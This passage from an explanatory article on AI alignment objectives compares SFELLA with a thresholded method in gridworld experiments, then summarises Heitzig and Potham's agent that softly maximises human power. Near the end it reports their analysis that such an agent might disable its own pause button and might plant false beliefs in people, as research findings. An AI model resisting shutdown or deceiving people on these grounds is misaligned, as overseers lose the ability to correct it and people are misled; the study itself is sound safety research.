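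All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so Smith and colleagues compared their average scores over 5,000 training episodes. The scoring gave one unit of the alignment objective 10 to 50 times the weight of one unit of performance. They also multiplied one of the two rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100 to see how much the methods depended on the scale of the rewards. Each cell below lists SFELLA first and the thresholded method second.

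| World | Original rewards | Performance × 100 | Alignment × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 5.38 / 2.04 | −4.33 / −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 27.11 / 27.41 | 16.39 / 17.02 |
| Box | 11.06 / 10.91 | 10.86 / 9.90 | 2.97 / 10.67 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.98 / 2.06 |

SFELLA scored higher in 23 of the 36 combinations of world and scale, often by a small margin. Its advantage was clearest with breakable bottles, where mistakes are permanent. It performed well when the performance rewards were larger, but much less well when the alignment penalties were 100 times larger. Smith and colleagues designed their functions for values between about −3 and 3. A soft maximin agent doesn't require a threshold, but its objectives must still be on a suitable scale.

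These experiments don't test a soft minimum over time, because each estimate is a total over an episode, so a good moment can still make up for a bad one within the same objective. They also used only two objectives, too few to show whether the method prevents paralysis when there are dozens.

### A soft minimum of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI agent that tries to preserve and increase people's ability to reach their goals. For each person, the agent considers many possible goals, without guessing which ones the person actually has. It estimates the probability that the person could reach each goal and adds up the squares of these probabilities. The sum, X, works like a number of reliable options, and the person's power is log₂ X bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has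 X = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

With the settings that Heitzig and Potham use, the agent's reward at each moment is

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^1.1,

with one term for each person. The agent seeks a high expected discounted sum of these rewards. People with few options dominate the sum, because someone with X = 1 adds 1 to the bracket and someone with X = 1,000 adds only 0.001. If the agent takes away a person's last choice between two options, that person's term rises from 0.5 to 1. Another person who already has at least two options contributes at most 0.5, so no increase in their power can make up for the loss. Smaller losses are open to trade. If two people have the same large number of options, giving one of them two more makes up for taking one from the other.

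The exponent 1.1 also makes the agent averse to inequality across time. Suppose two people can either take turns having 1 bit and 2 bits, or both have 1 bit now and 2 bits later. Without discounting, the total penalties are 1.457 and 1.467, so the agent slightly prefers taking turns. Unlike a worst-state objective, this one lets later gains make up for an earlier loss. *Soft* maximisation here means that the agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, which is different from using a soft minimum. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if their measure misses some important aspect of power.

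*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out similar requirements as axioms. No gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who is equally powerful, and moving power to an earlier time counts as an improvement. The second axiom is an explicit form of the impatience that treating all times equally rules out.

Heitzig and Potham also work out how their agent would behave in several simple situations. It would make commitments, so that people know what will happen when they give an order, and it would avoid overwhelming them with options. It would also ask for confirmation, for example asking twice if the person is fairly patient and makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time. But if it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually enable only the pause button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it believed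 that it greatly empowered people, it might disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. Giving the worst-off person priority therefore doesn't ensure that an agent accepts being switched off.

The only experiment used a small grid world with one person, one robot and a locked door. The robot received no reward for opening the door and didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This shows that a simple learner can discover helpful behaviour by trying to increase someone's power. But with only one person, the experiment couldn't test the priority given to the worst-off, and it didn't include a pause or destroy button.
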